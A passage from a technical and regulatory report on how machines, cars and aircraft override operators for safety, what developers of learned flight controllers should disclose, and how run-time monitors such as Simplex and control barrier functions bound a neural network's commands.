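An interlock must also stop the machine before a worker who opens the guard can reach the moving parts. Under the international standard ISO 13855, the guard has to be at least as far from those parts as a person can move while the machine stops. If a person walks at 1.6 meters per second, a machine that stops in half a second needs a distance of 0.8 meters, plus an allowance for reaching through the gap. A centrifuge that takes 30 seconds to stop would need 48 meters. Such machines therefore have a guard that stays locked until the movement has ended, so the interlock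 blocks the command to open the guard as well as the command to run the machine. If a person could get trapped behind the guard, they must be able to release the lock from inside.

The emergency stop overrides every other function. ISO 13850 requires it to work at all times and in every operating mode, but it must not disable other protection, such as a device for freeing trapped people. It can cut power at once, or brake the machine under power and then cut the power, which often stops a heavy spinning part sooner. Releasing the button must not restart the machine.

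The emergency stop is a large red button on a yellow background. It is within easy reach, unlike the guarded switches on an airliner, because pressing it by mistake does little harm. But someone has to notice the danger and press it in time, so it is only a backup to guards and interlocks.

### Controlled bypass for maintenance

Maintenance workers sometimes have to see a machine move with its guard open, for example to adjust a tool. If the designers provide no way to do this, workers may defeat the guard's interlock by taping down its switch or fitting a spare magnet to it. In 2006, Germany's statutory accident insurers estimated that workers permanently or occasionally defeated about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines. The figure is old and covers one industry, but it suggests that workers may soon defeat an interlock that gets in the way of necessary work. Regulation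 152's warning about false braking reflects the same concern.

A controlled bypass replaces one protection with others. The worker turns a selector with a key or enters a code, which disables automatic operation. The machine then moves only at low speed and only while the worker holds a control. Industrial robots are usually limited to 250 millimeters per second in this mode, so a robot can move up to 25 centimeters in the second a worker might take to react. The worker also holds a three-position switch that allows movement only in the middle position, so the robot stops if the worker lets go or squeezes hard in alarm. For repairs that do not need movement, the safer method is to disconnect the power and lock the power switch in the off position.

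### The EU Machinery Regulation

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 puts many of these principles into law for machines sold in the European Union. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from January 20, 2027.

A machine must have a control that brings it safely to a complete stop, and stop controls must have priority over start controls. A machine must also have an emergency stop that works in every mode, unless it is handheld or hand-guided or an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. When a worker selects a mode that allows movement with a guard open, the machine must disable all other modes. It must also require the worker to keep holding a control, limit the risk of the movement, and prevent anyone from setting off a dangerous movement by triggering a sensor. If a design cannot meet all these conditions, the mode must activate other protective measures.

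The instructions must cover the intended use, foreseeable misuse, the risks that remain despite the safeguards, and what to do after an accident or breakdown. If a machine is likely to jam, the instructions must explain how to clear the jam safely. Manufacturers may publish the instructions digitally but must keep them online for the machine's expected lifetime, and for at least ten years. A buyer who asks at the time of purchase must get a free paper copy.

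The regulation also covers control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and varying levels of autonomy. Such a system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Where software performs a safety function, the system must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer or user must be able to keep that data for a year. The limits of the safety functions must come from the manufacturer's risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

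A robot that learns to pack boxes faster may change its path inside a fenced area, but it must not learn to reach over the fence or reduce its stopping distance margin. This division is sensible because engineers can check a fixed boundary without predicting every path inside it. It is less helpful when the danger is inside the boundary, as when a robot and a worker share the same space.

Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must also communicate to operators, in a way they can understand, what it is going to do and why. This goes further than the aviation rules on alerts, which do not require a display for every automatic movement. But an accurate explanation may be hard to extract from a neural network, and a worker may have no time to read it. Showing where a robot arm will move next would often be more useful than explaining why.

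The regulation does not define "self-evolving." The term clearly covers a controller that keeps learning after sale, but it is less clear whether it covers a neural network that engineers train and then freeze. This matters because most manufacturers may assess their own machines, but an independent body must assess safety components and embedded systems that use self-evolving machine learning to perform a safety function. A developer could avoid this assessment by arguing that a frozen network no longer evolves, even though its mistakes may be just as hard to predict. The EU AI Act imposes separate duties on some of the same systems.

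An employer can also take on the manufacturer's legal duties by retraining a controller after sale in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee and that creates a new hazard requiring additional protection.

### Three functions compared

The table compares functions that oppose an operator's command in order to prevent imminent harm. It covers US rules for new airliners, and UN and EU rules for cars and industrial machines.

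| | Stick pusher on an airliner | Emergency braking in a car | Guard interlock on a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground for automatic override | The pilot may be unable to recover once a stall has developed | The driver has not responded to an imminent collision | A worker could reach moving parts |
| Disclosure owed | Design, failure modes and safety assessment to the FAA; operation and failure procedures in the manuals | Design documents and a list of interrupting actions to the approval authority; warnings and a yellow light for the driver | Risk assessment in a technical file that authorities can request; remaining risks in the instructions |
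| Means of operator override | A button or switch that disables the pusher | Kick-down, the turn signal or another listed action; an off switch in some cars | None in normal operation; a restricted mode for maintenance |

In the United States, car manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no regulator approves the design before sale. FMVSS 127 requires the car to pass tests and to alert the driver to malfunctions, but it does not require the manufacturer to submit a safety analysis like the one required for an airliner. NHTSA may therefore learn about a cause of false braking only when drivers complain.

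## What a developer must show and disclose for a learned controller

The disclosure rules assume that engineers know how a controller behaves because they wrote its control law. But the developer of a learned controller finds out how it behaves mainly by testing it. If the tests miss a dangerous situation, the regulator may hear about it only from operators, as happened with false braking.

### Where learned controllers already move actuators

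In civil aviation, machine learning still mostly advises people. EASA (2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September that companies were exploring it as an aid to aircrew and air traffic controllers, and that it expected near-term uses to be "incremental rather than dramatic." Concept Paper Issue 02, EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning, includes the example of software that suggests a radio frequency to the pilot. It also describes an automatic taxiing system, studied with Boeing, that would move the aircraft on the ground.

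Elsewhere, learned controllers already command movement. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions in a race in Abu Dhabi, using a neural network that sent commands directly to the motors without a conventional controller. In May and June, software from the German defense company Helsing flew a Saab Gripen E fighter through simulated long-range combat with a pilot aboard. Also in June, Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in cars that neural networks steer and brake, with an employee in the front passenger seat. In January 2026, the robot maker Figure said that a neural network had replaced more than 100,000 lines of hand-written code for balancing and moving its humanoid robot.

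None of these examples provides the evidence an airliner would need. The Gripen made only three test flights with the software, a racing drone has nobody aboard, and a car or a robot can usually stop.

### Frozen controllers and controllers that keep learning

Most developers freeze a controller after training, so it gives the same output for the same inputs until someone installs a new version. Other controllers keep adjusting their own parameters in service. This can help after damage, when the aircraft no longer responds as its designers expected, but the controller in flight then differs from the one the developer tested.

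The rudder law from the beginning of this report, δ = −k · r, shows the difference. Suppose the controller increases k for as long as it measures a swing, at the rate

dk/dt = η · r²

where η sets how fast it learns. If η is 0.01, r is in degrees per second and the sensor sticks at two degrees per second, k rises from 0.5 to 2.9 within a minute. The same false reading then commands 5.8 degrees of rudder instead of one. A manual that gave the figure as one degree would have been right at first and badly wrong a minute later.

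*Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) describes how NASA and Boeing tested both kinds of network on a modified F-15B fighter. The first flights, in 1999, used networks trained beforehand to estimate how the aircraft responded to its controls. In 2003, the networks updated these estimates during flight, but the flight controls did not make full use of them. From 2006 to 2008, a network that kept learning helped produce the control commands themselves.

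This last network improved pitch control under simulated structural damage. With control surface faults, the results ranged from slightly better pitch control to occasional rolling oscillations, which the pilot's inputs helped to sustain. Engineers then changed the network's inputs and learning rules, and the results improved considerably. The tests show that learning in flight can help a damaged aircraft, but that the benefit depends on which part has failed, and a developer cannot know that in advance.

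For now, EASA would not allow an airliner to use a controller that keeps learning during operation. It told the trade publisher Halldale, in *Navigating the Runway*, that developers must retrain certified systems on the ground and introduce each new version through a documented change process. Disclosure is possible because each version is fixed and can be described.

### Does the US disclosure law already apply?

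The argument that existing law is enough is based on the US statute, which covers systems that act without a crew command on something the airplane needs for control. A learned controller can be such a system, in which case the manufacturer must disclose its functions and failure modes. The statute applies whether engineers or a training program produced the control law.

This reasoning applies to a new or amended type certificate for a transport airplane. It does not cover a network that only makes suggestions, because the aircraft does not act on them until the pilot accepts. But if the network's output goes directly to the autopilot as a new target altitude, the aircraft changes its flight path without a crew command, so the developer should have to disclose that network too.

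Disclosing a learned controller's "failure modes" is difficult because the FAA needs to know what triggers each failure, and a developer cannot determine this by inspecting a neural network. Failures are easy to list by output. A controller can act when it should not, fail to act, act too strongly or too late, or oscillate. EASA's Concept Paper asks developers for this kind of classification and for ways to detect each failure. But nearly the same list would fit any controller. For MCAS, the entry would have been "moves the stabilizer nose-down when not needed," which leaves out that a single false sensor reading was enough to cause it.

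### Why the triggers are hard to find

Engineers look for triggers in a conventional design by asking, part by part, what happens if a sensor sticks, a wire breaks or a comparison between two values gives the wrong answer. A learned controller can produce a dangerous output even when every part works as built, because its training data included nothing like the current situation.

Trying every input isn't practical either. If a controller uses 12 measurements and engineers divide the range of each into 20 steps, there are 20¹² combinations, or about four quadrillion. A computer simulating a million per second would need about 130 years, and it could still miss an error that falls between two steps or depends on the order of events. A hand-written law may have just as many inputs, but its form makes most tests unnecessary. The rudder law is a straight line through zero, so one accurate measurement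 gives its output everywhere.

EASA acknowledges that requirements may not fully describe the behavior of a system that learns from data. This particularly weakens the third category of the US statute, which covers only dangerous failures that the manufacturer anticipates. A developer who tests less will anticipate fewer of these failures, and so can honestly list fewer.

Hand-written software can have hidden triggers too. Airbus seems not to have foreseen the data spikes that got past the A330's filter on Qantas 72. But investigators could trace the event to a particular rule, which Airbus could then rewrite. A developer who retrains a network to remove one fault may change its behavior in situations it previously handled safely.

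### The operational design domain

If a developer can't list the triggers, it can state the conditions in which it has shown the controller to work. These conditions form the operational design domain, which might include speeds, altitudes, weights, flap settings and weather. EASA uses that term for the learned component and "operational domain" for the system around it. Under the Concept Paper, developers should detect when inputs leave either domain and keep the aircraft safe when they do.

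Checking a few numbers against their limits is simple but may not be enough. The two frozen sensors on Lufthansa 1829 gave ordinary values, so checking each reading separately would not have revealed the fault. It would have shown up only in the combination of angle of attack, speed and altitude, so the domain has to specify which combinations are normal. For camera images, which contain millions of values, even describing the domain's boundary is difficult. EASA suggests that a separate program could check whether an image resembles the training data.

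A stated domain also gives little information about how the controller behaves just outside it. Suppose a developer states a crosswind limit of 30 knots, but tests beyond that limit show that the controller works normally up to 38 knots and then suddenly commands full rudder. If a gust increases the crosswind by two knots per second, the crew has four seconds between leaving the domain and losing control of the rudder. That is only one second more than test pilots wait in cruise after recognizing a failure. The developer should therefore disclose how far beyond the limit it tested, where the first dangerous command appeared, and whether performance worsened gradually or suddenly.

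### Average performance and weak regions

Within the domain, a developer can measure how often the controller is wrong. The error rate on new data is usually higher than on the training data, by an amount called the generalization gap:

E(new data) = E(training data) + gap

Developers can estimate an upper limit for the gap, and EASA wants them to include that limit in the safety assessment. But EASA warns that these errors are averages. Suppose an aircraft spends 0.1% of its flight hours in freezing rain, and the controller gives a dangerous command once every 100 hours in those conditions and never in others. The average is one dangerous command in 100,000 flight hours, which meets the target for a major failure condition, but the risk to a crew in freezing rain is 1,000 times higher.

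For this reason, the Concept Paper tells developers to look for regions of the domain where errors are concentrated. They can then collect more data, change the design or exclude those conditions. A list of the regions they find is probably the closest substitute for a list of triggers. Pilots can also use it, because "do not use in freezing rain" is much clearer guidance than an average error rate.

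The list will still be incomplete. A developer would need about 30 million representative hours without a particular failure to show with 95% confidence that it occurs less than once in 10 million hours, the limit for a hazardous condition. Simulation can provide those hours, but it will not reveal a weakness that depends on something missing from the simulator.

EASA deals with this by limiting what learned components may do. Aviation engineers assign each component a development assurance level based on how severe a failure an error in it could contribute to: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major and D for minor. At first, EASA will accept supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known correct answers, only at level C or below. It will accept unsupervised learning, in which the data have no such answers, only at level D.

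These limits are sensible, but they depend on accurate severity ratings. Boeing rated unintended MCAS movement in the normal flight envelope as major, and a similar rating could have let a supervised network perform that function. A developer that is too optimistic about how pilots will respond to a failure can rate it too low before anyone has tested the network, which makes EASA's limit too loose.

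### Confidence and out-of-domain alerts

Some networks can estimate how uncertain their outputs are. The Concept Paper distinguishes uncertainty caused by gaps in the training data, which more data can reduce, from uncertainty caused by randomness in the measurements, such as sensor noise, some of which will remain. The system could alert the pilot when either kind becomes too large, or when the aircraft has left the controller's domain.

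Such an alert can easily be wrong more often than right. Suppose an aircraft is outside the domain in one of every 10,000 flight hours, and the alert goes off in 99% of those hours but also in one of every 1,000 others. Over 10,000 hours, it will give about one correct alert and ten false ones. F-16 pilots learned to ignore ground warnings for a similar reason. A network can also report high confidence in a wrong answer, so the developer has to show how often the controller was wrong when its reported confidence was high.

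The developer should also collect evidence after the aircraft enters service. EASA wants the developer to decide before approval which data to record and what deterioration would require action. For example, if airlines start flying new routes in hotter weather, the developer should be able to see from the recordings, before an accident happens, that conditions no longer match those in the training data.

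### Pilots never needed the source code

Airline pilots need only the facts that change what they look for or do, and a neural network's internal numbers are not among them. Developers may object that these disclosure requirements are excessive because pilots have never read an autopilot's source code, but pilots can learn and use these facts without reading any code.

This is true, but someone else did read the source code. An engineer who knows the control law can write in the manual that a function acts above 20 degrees nose-up, and a regulator can check that statement. With a learned controller, nobody can derive such a statement from the design. Pilots still need the same information, so the developer has to get it another way.

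The invented thrust-limiting function from the discussion of manuals could instead use a neural network to decide when to reduce thrust. After two million simulated go-arounds, the developer might report that the function normally acts between 17 and 24 degrees nose-up, but that it acted at only 11 degrees in 12 cases, all in severe turbulence with the flaps fully extended. The regulator would want to see those 12 cases, and the manual could warn pilots that the function may reduce thrust early in severe turbulence.

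Alternatively, the developer could add one line of ordinary code that prevents any reduction below 18 degrees. The manual could then give an exact limit again, and pilots would not have to remember the exception. The network would still control what happens above 18 degrees, but it could no longer surprise a pilot in a normal climb. Where such a limit is possible, it seems better than a longer warning.

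### Retraining and retrofits

The US statute requires a new submission when a change would "materially alter" an earlier one. The material change to MCAS, a larger maximum movement, was easy to state. But retraining a network may change every number in it while leaving its behavior almost the same, or improve its average performance while making it worse in a few situations.

A developer could run the old and new versions on the same large set of recorded and simulated flights and report where their commands differ. If they differ by more than half a degree of elevator in 300 cases out of a million, engineers can examine all 300. The comparison would miss situations outside the set, but the FAA would learn much more from it than from a statement that average accuracy had improved.

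The statute requires none of this for a retrofit under a supplemental type certificate, even though an airliner manufacturer that installed the same network at the factory would have to disclose it. The FAA can still set special conditions for the retrofit. But the gap is a problem because a small company with a new kind of controller is more likely to modify an existing airliner than to build its own.

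### Who can override at each of EASA's levels

EASA classifies systems that use machine learning by how much authority they have. Its Concept Paper describes six levels, and its more recent account adds a Level 0 for systems that process information in the background without any link to a decision.

| Level | What the system does | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather and analyze information | Makes every decision |
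| 1B | Helps the operator choose between options | Makes every decision |
| 2A | Carries out actions under the operator's direction | Can check every decision and intervene in every action |
| 2B | Makes some decisions and acts on them | Can intervene in every action, but shares authority |
| 3A | Decides and acts by itself | Can override selected decisions when safety requires it, after an alert |
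| 3B | Decides and acts by itself | Cannot override |

Under this scheme, a learned version of MCAS would be Level 2 only if the pilot could stop each movement. A learned version of Airbus's hard-limit envelope protection would seem to be Level 3, even with two pilots in the cockpit, because the pilots could not exceed the limits through the normal controls. Issue 02 gives no guidance for Level 3.

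A developer might avoid this result by classifying the whole flight control system instead of the protection function. EASA tells applicants to consider the operator's overall task and not to divide a system into small functions, because dividing it could make the level too high. It also tells them to choose the higher level when in doubt. For automatic overrides, the instruction to choose the higher level should take priority, because a pilot may have little control over one function even while directing the flight as a whole.

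### What EASA expects a system to explain

EASA sets separate objectives for what a system must explain to its users. At Level 1A, it considers the existing rules on cockpit design sufficient. From Level 1B upward, the developer must identify which outputs need explaining and explain them clearly enough for the pilot to judge whether a decision or action is appropriate. The amount of detail should suit the pilot's expertise and the urgency of the situation, and pilots should be able to ask for more.

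Timing is the hardest part of disclosure for a controller that can override a command. In EASA's example, a system that lowers the landing gear, which slows the aircraft, should inform the crew beforehand, partly so that the movement does not startle them. Advance notice works for a planned action, but an unplanned one can end before the crew finishes reading about it. A 12-word message takes three seconds to read at 240 words per minute, and the false command on Qantas 72 lasted less than two seconds.

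EASA also counts what pilots learn in training as a form of explanation, since they can use it to interpret the system's behavior without reading anything. In a sudden override, it is probably the only explanation they will have time to use. This training again depends on the developer knowing when the controller will act.

The Concept Paper's other human-factors objectives cover how people and systems share tasks, communicate, and deal with errors and failures. EASA's 2026 paper warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough." It suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions, a test that Boeing's assumptions about MCAS would have had trouble passing.

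### EASA's proposed rules

The Concept Paper is not binding. EASA's 2023 roadmap says the agency was already applying its first two concept papers to individual projects through special conditions. On November 10, 2025, EASA published its first proposal for general rules, NPA 2025-07 (a notice of proposed amendment), which sets out requirements for trustworthy AI across aviation.

The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning but leaves reinforcement learning for later. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. This is a large omission because reinforcement learning is one of the main ways to train controllers, and it is how the Delft drone learned to race. A developer can also use supervised learning to train a controller, for example to imitate an existing control law or recorded pilots, but the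 controller may copy their mistakes.

Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* says that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to fit the general requirements into the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's September 2026 account of its work does not list that proposal, but it does list Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, which appeared on June 3. The new issue adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems, and EASA accepted comments on it until August 12 (EASA, 2026). There is therefore draft guidance on reinforcement learning, but no proposed rule.

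mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the new issue's opening chapters, describes two kinds of oversight for Level 3. In one, a person at a distance intervenes after an alert. In the other, an independent system takes over the human supervisor's role, so that the operator override becomes another automatic one. The post also reports that a system with a proven overall safety benefit could qualify for a slightly lower assurance level, though not where its failure would be catastrophic. This would let developers count accidents prevented as well as failures, but their estimates of accidents prevented would need as much scrutiny as their failure rates.

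### The FAA's roadmap and the joint standard

The FAA has published less detail. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles for approving AI in aircraft and leaves most of the methods for later. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which changes in service. It proposes starting with lower-risk uses, and it warns against treating AI as a person because responsibility has to stay with the people who design and use it.

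Both agencies are looking to industry for a detailed method. A joint group of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, has been preparing a process for developing and certifying machine learning systems. The standard is called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It was still a draft in 2025, when EASA put an update from the group on the agenda of its annual AI event.

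With a shared standard, manufacturers would not have to prepare different evidence for each regulator. Compliance would mainly show that a developer had managed its data, training and tests properly. As with conventional software, a good process makes errors less likely but does not reveal which ones remain, so the regulator would still need the measured results.

### How the EU AI Act reaches aviation

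The EU AI Act, in force since August 1, 2024, covers both disclosure and operator override. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to come with instructions that state their accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could make them unsafe. This suits a learned controller better than the US statute's wording because it requires disclosure of measured performance as well as failure modes. Article 14 requires that people be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it.

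Neither article applies directly to aircraft. The Act leaves aviation to its own regulator, but Article 108 requires the European Commission to take these requirements into account when it makes aviation rules about AI used as a safety component. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for this work, lists more than a dozen sets of rules to amend, including those on airworthiness, air operations and pilot licensing. The airworthiness rules also cover supplemental type certificates, so Europe could avoid the American gap for retrofits.

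This indirect route makes sense especially for Article 14. The article describes a stop button, or something similar, that brings a system to a halt in a safe state, but an aircraft in flight cannot safely halt. EASA will have to translate this into a requirement that the pilot can disengage the controller and still fly the aircraft.

An amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date is for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. For airliners, however, the date when EASA finishes its rules matters more, because until then Articles 13 and 14 create no duty that a pilot or an airline could rely on.

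### Pilots and developers

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, told Halldale that humans must remain "the sole decision-making authority." It opposes rules that could give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings, and considers a system unsuitable if people cannot understand how it reaches its outputs. It also wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aircraft system.

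Taken literally, the first demand would rule out not only AI but also stick pushers and hard limits, which already have operational authority and which pilots fly with every day. The association's case is stronger if it relies on the second demand, because engineers can state when a stick pusher will act and investigators can check whether it acted correctly, but both may be impossible for a neural network.

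The developers' best argument is that some learned systems may prevent accidents that conventional ones cannot. EASA accepts that this is possible, and the F-15B flights give it some support, since engineers cannot write a separate control law for every way an aircraft might be damaged. Developers can also point out that a readable control law did not prevent the MCAS accidents. A learned controller with extensive published test results might be better understood than a hand-written one that its manufacturer has described only piecemeal.

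But the MCAS comparison works only if developers disclose those results, including the failures. If a conventional controller does the job nearly as well, there is little reason to accept a learned controller whose triggers nobody can list. The case for a learned controller is stronger after severe damage, when the conventional control law may no longer work and the pilots may have no safer alternative.

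## Limiting a learned controller while it runs

A developer can stop a learned controller's dangerous commands from reaching the actuators without being able to list them all. In the invented thrust-limiting function, one line of ordinary code did this for a single measurement, the pitch angle. Run-time assurance does this for the aircraft's motion as a whole. A simpler program, which engineers can verify by conventional methods, checks the learned controller's commands as it runs and replaces the unsafe ones.

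### Proposing, checking and replacing a command

The following steps repeat many times a second:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts where that command would take the aircraft.
3. If a simple backup controller could still recover from there, the command goes to the actuators unchanged.
4. If not, the actuators receive the backup's command, or the safe command closest to the proposed one.
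5. Once the danger has passed, the monitor can return control to the learned controller.

The monitor has to intervene before the aircraft reaches a limit, because the backup needs room to work. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 100 meters per second towards an altitude floor, and the backup can pull up with an upward acceleration of 20 m/s² (a load factor of about 3 g). The height it needs to level off is

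v² / (2a) = 100² / (2 × 20) = 250 meters

If a descending aircraft needs 250 meters to level off, then at 200 meters above the floor it has not yet broken the limit but can no longer avoid doing so. If the sensors, computers and actuators together take half a second to respond, the aircraft descends another 50 meters before it starts to level off, so the monitor has to act at 300 meters.

This calculation is accurate only if the assumed pull-up acceleration is correct. If tail damage reduces that acceleration to 15 m/s², the aircraft needs 383 meters including the delay, and a monitor that acts at 300 meters acts too late. A learned controller is also most useful when damage is severe, so a monitor designed for a healthy aircraft may fail in the situation that justified using the network.

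### Simplex and the ASTM F3269 standard

Engineers call the combination of a capable controller and a dependable backup the Simplex architecture. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace it to a 1998 proposal for safely upgrading control software while a machine runs. Lui Sha, who applied it to aerospace in 2001, described it as "using simplicity to control complexity."

ASTM International, a standards organization, published a version for drones in 2017. The 2021 revision, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269), calls the unverified part the "complex function." This can be a neural network or a car component that never went through aviation's development process. Four verified parts surround it. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor checks for misbehavior, a recovery function supplies backup commands, and a switch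 passes on either the complex function's commands or the backup commands.

The standard distinguishes the bounds that the aircraft must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor acts. In the example above, the floor is a bound and the threshold is 300 meters above it. If the monitor also returned control at 300 meters, the two controllers could alternate rapidly, so a designer might have it wait until the aircraft is 400 meters above the floor.

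Developers must also show that, for every condition in which the learned controller may operate, they have a monitor that can detect its misbehavior and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, they must build it or prohibit operation in that condition.

Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped to write the revision, explain that the verified parts need the assurance level that the function itself would have required. A network doing a level A job would need a level A monitor, switch and backup. The demands on these parts can be severe. If the network gives a potentially catastrophic command once in 100 flight hours, and p is the chance that the monitor or backup fails to deal with it, the catastrophic target requires

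10⁻² × p ≤ 10⁻⁹

so p can be at most 1 in 10 million. Testing cannot establish such a figure directly, which is why the monitor has to be simple enough to verify by analysis.

The monitor lets developers update the network after certification with few changes to the approval. But it checks only certain limits. A new version could fly quite differently within them, and pilots would still need to know about the change.

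### Control barrier functions

Switching to a backup replaces the whole command, even if a small correction would have been enough. A control barrier function lets a monitor work out that correction. Engineers first choose a function h(x) of the aircraft's state x (its height, speed and so on) that is positive when the aircraft has room to spare and zero at the last moment when it can still recover. The safe set contains every state in which

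h(x) ≥ 0

For the altitude floor, a suitable function is

h = z − v² / (2a)

where z is the height above the floor, v is the rate of descent and a is the greatest available pull-up. At 350 meters and 100 meters per second, h is 100 meters. Height alone would not work as a barrier function, because an aircraft just above the floor could be level or diving.

The monitor then limits how fast h may fall:

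dh/dt ≥ −α · h

Here α is a positive constant that the engineers choose. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly, but the permitted rate of decrease shrinks as h does and reaches zero at the boundary. An aircraft that starts in the safe set and always meets this condition therefore stays there. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) gives a more general version, in which any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero can replace α · h.

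If the learned controller proposes the command u₀, the monitor looks for the command u that solves

minimize (u − u₀)² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α · h

A computer can usually solve this quickly. If u₀ already meets the condition, the solution is u₀ itself and the monitor changes nothing.

In the altitude example, u is the upward acceleration, and the condition becomes

u ≥ a · (1 − α · h / v)

The table shows the result for an aircraft descending at 100 meters per second, with α set to 0.5 per second.

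| Height above the floor | h | Smallest pull-up allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 450 meters | 200 meters | 0 m/s² |
| 350 meters | 100 meters | 10 m/s² |
| 300 meters | 50 meters | 15 m/s² |
| 250 meters | 0 meters | 20 m/s² |

At 350 meters, the monitor would raise a proposed acceleration of 4 m/s² to 10 m/s² but leave one of 12 m/s² unchanged. A larger α would restrict the learned controller less but require sharper corrections. With α at 2 per second, the monitor would not intervene until 300 meters and would then need the full pull-up within about half a second. To allow for a half-second response delay, engineers can subtract another 0.5 · v from h.

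Finding a suitable h is difficult for a real aircraft, whose state has many more variables. Some developers train a neural network to serve as h, but then somebody has to verify that network too. Henzinger and colleagues propose checking it during operation, only for the states the machine could soon reach, which is far less work than checking all of them. If the monitor takes a reading every 0.1 seconds and the backup needs 5 seconds of warning, each check must cover the next 5.2 seconds and finish in less than 0.1 seconds. The method worked in a case study of a satellite rendezvous, but it only gives a warning, so a verified backup still has to be ready.

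### Flight tests on a modified F-16

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. In September 2024, they worked with the US Air Force Test Pilot School to test a system called Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for testing flight software. A human pilot flew all 14 test scenarios and deliberately tried to break the limits. A neural network can fly the VISTA, but none flew it in these tests.

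Guardrails does not solve the minimization above, because doing so would have required too much computation for its aircraft model. It repeatedly simulates a backup maneuver, a level 180-degree turn, and takes h as the smallest safety margin along the simulated path. It then blends the two commands, much as in a gradual handover, except that λ is now the backup's share:

u = (1 − λ) · u(pilot) + λ · u(backup), with λ = e^(−βh)

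The constant β determines how close to a limit the aircraft must be before the backup has a noticeable effect. If β is 0.01 per meter and h is 100 meters, the backup's share λ is 37%. A pilot who pushes for 0.5 g near the floor while the backup commands 2 g would then get about 1.05 g.

Unlike the least-change method, blending also alters safe commands. If the same pilot pulled 4 g to get away from the floor, the blend would at first deliver only about 3.3 g. In the tests, λ fell quickly once the pilot turned away from an altitude limit, so the effect may be brief.

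| Limit | What the pilot tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulling much harder | The measured load exceeded the limit by fractions of a g |
| Altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | Climbing and descending through the limits | The aircraft stayed within them but oscillated mildly |
| A geofence (a boundary on the map) | Flying at it, then rolling towards it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft flew along the boundary, with the backup almost fully in control |
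| Geofence, altitude floor and load factor together | Repeated attempts over 10 minutes | The geofence and floor held, with small overshoots in load factor |

Singletary and colleagues count every scenario as a success, despite the overshoots. The overshoots occurred because Guardrails limited the load factor it commanded, and the aircraft's real response was more complicated than the model assumed. The model also treats the aircraft as a single point with no angle of attack and leaves out wind. The mathematical guarantee applies to the model, so it holds for the aircraft only as far as the model is accurate.

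The team could have reduced the oscillations near the altitude limits with a blend that favored the backup more strongly, but it wanted the pilot to keep partial control. Guardrails also began to act rather far from the floor. A monitor can cause one hazard while preventing another if its designers have not accounted for both. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and the team suggests adding limits on pitch and angle of attack.

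A pilot who deliberately tries to exceed the limits is a demanding test, but a faulty network could behave differently, reversing its commands many times a second. The evidence that Guardrails can restrain a learned controller is therefore indirect. Singletary runs a company that develops this kind of safety software, so an independent trial would be valuable.

### Safety nets for collision avoidance

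A developer can check a learned controller's outputs before the flight if the correct output is already known for every situation. It is known for a new generation of collision avoidance software, which advises pilots to turn, climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers calculate the best advice in advance and store it in tables. Even a much reduced table needs about 4 gigabytes of memory, while a recent flight management computer has about half a gigabyte. A neural network can reproduce most of the table in far less space, with some errors.

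Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, correct those errors with a second, smaller table. They ran their networks on every entry in the original tables of two simplified systems and stored the correct advice wherever a network was wrong. In operation, the program checks the smaller table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry there.

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
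|---|---|---|
| Situations in the original tables | About 2.2 million | About 36 million |
| Share that the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Exceptions stored | About 7,500 | About 810,000 |
| Total size | 4.8 megabytes | 223 megabytes |
| Time for one answer | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

The times are for a powerful desktop computer, but the software needs to give advice only about once a second, so there is ample margin.

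For the situations in the table, the list of exceptions contains every mistake the networks make, and developers of learned controllers usually cannot provide such a list. The generalization gap is also zero for these situations, because the networks receive no new inputs. This works only because each situation already had a correct answer and there were few enough situations to check. A controller that uses a dozen measurements has far too many situations to check, and one meant to do something new has no table to compare with.

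Real encounters also fall between the entries, and the program rounds each one to the nearest entry. The horizontal system's 41 bearings are on average nine degrees apart, so the program treats an aircraft four degrees off the nose as if it were straight ahead. The original tables interpolate between entries. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover continuous inputs, and that the full systems would have up to 10,000 times as many situations. The simplified horizontal system, for example, assumes that both aircraft always fly at about 120 knots.

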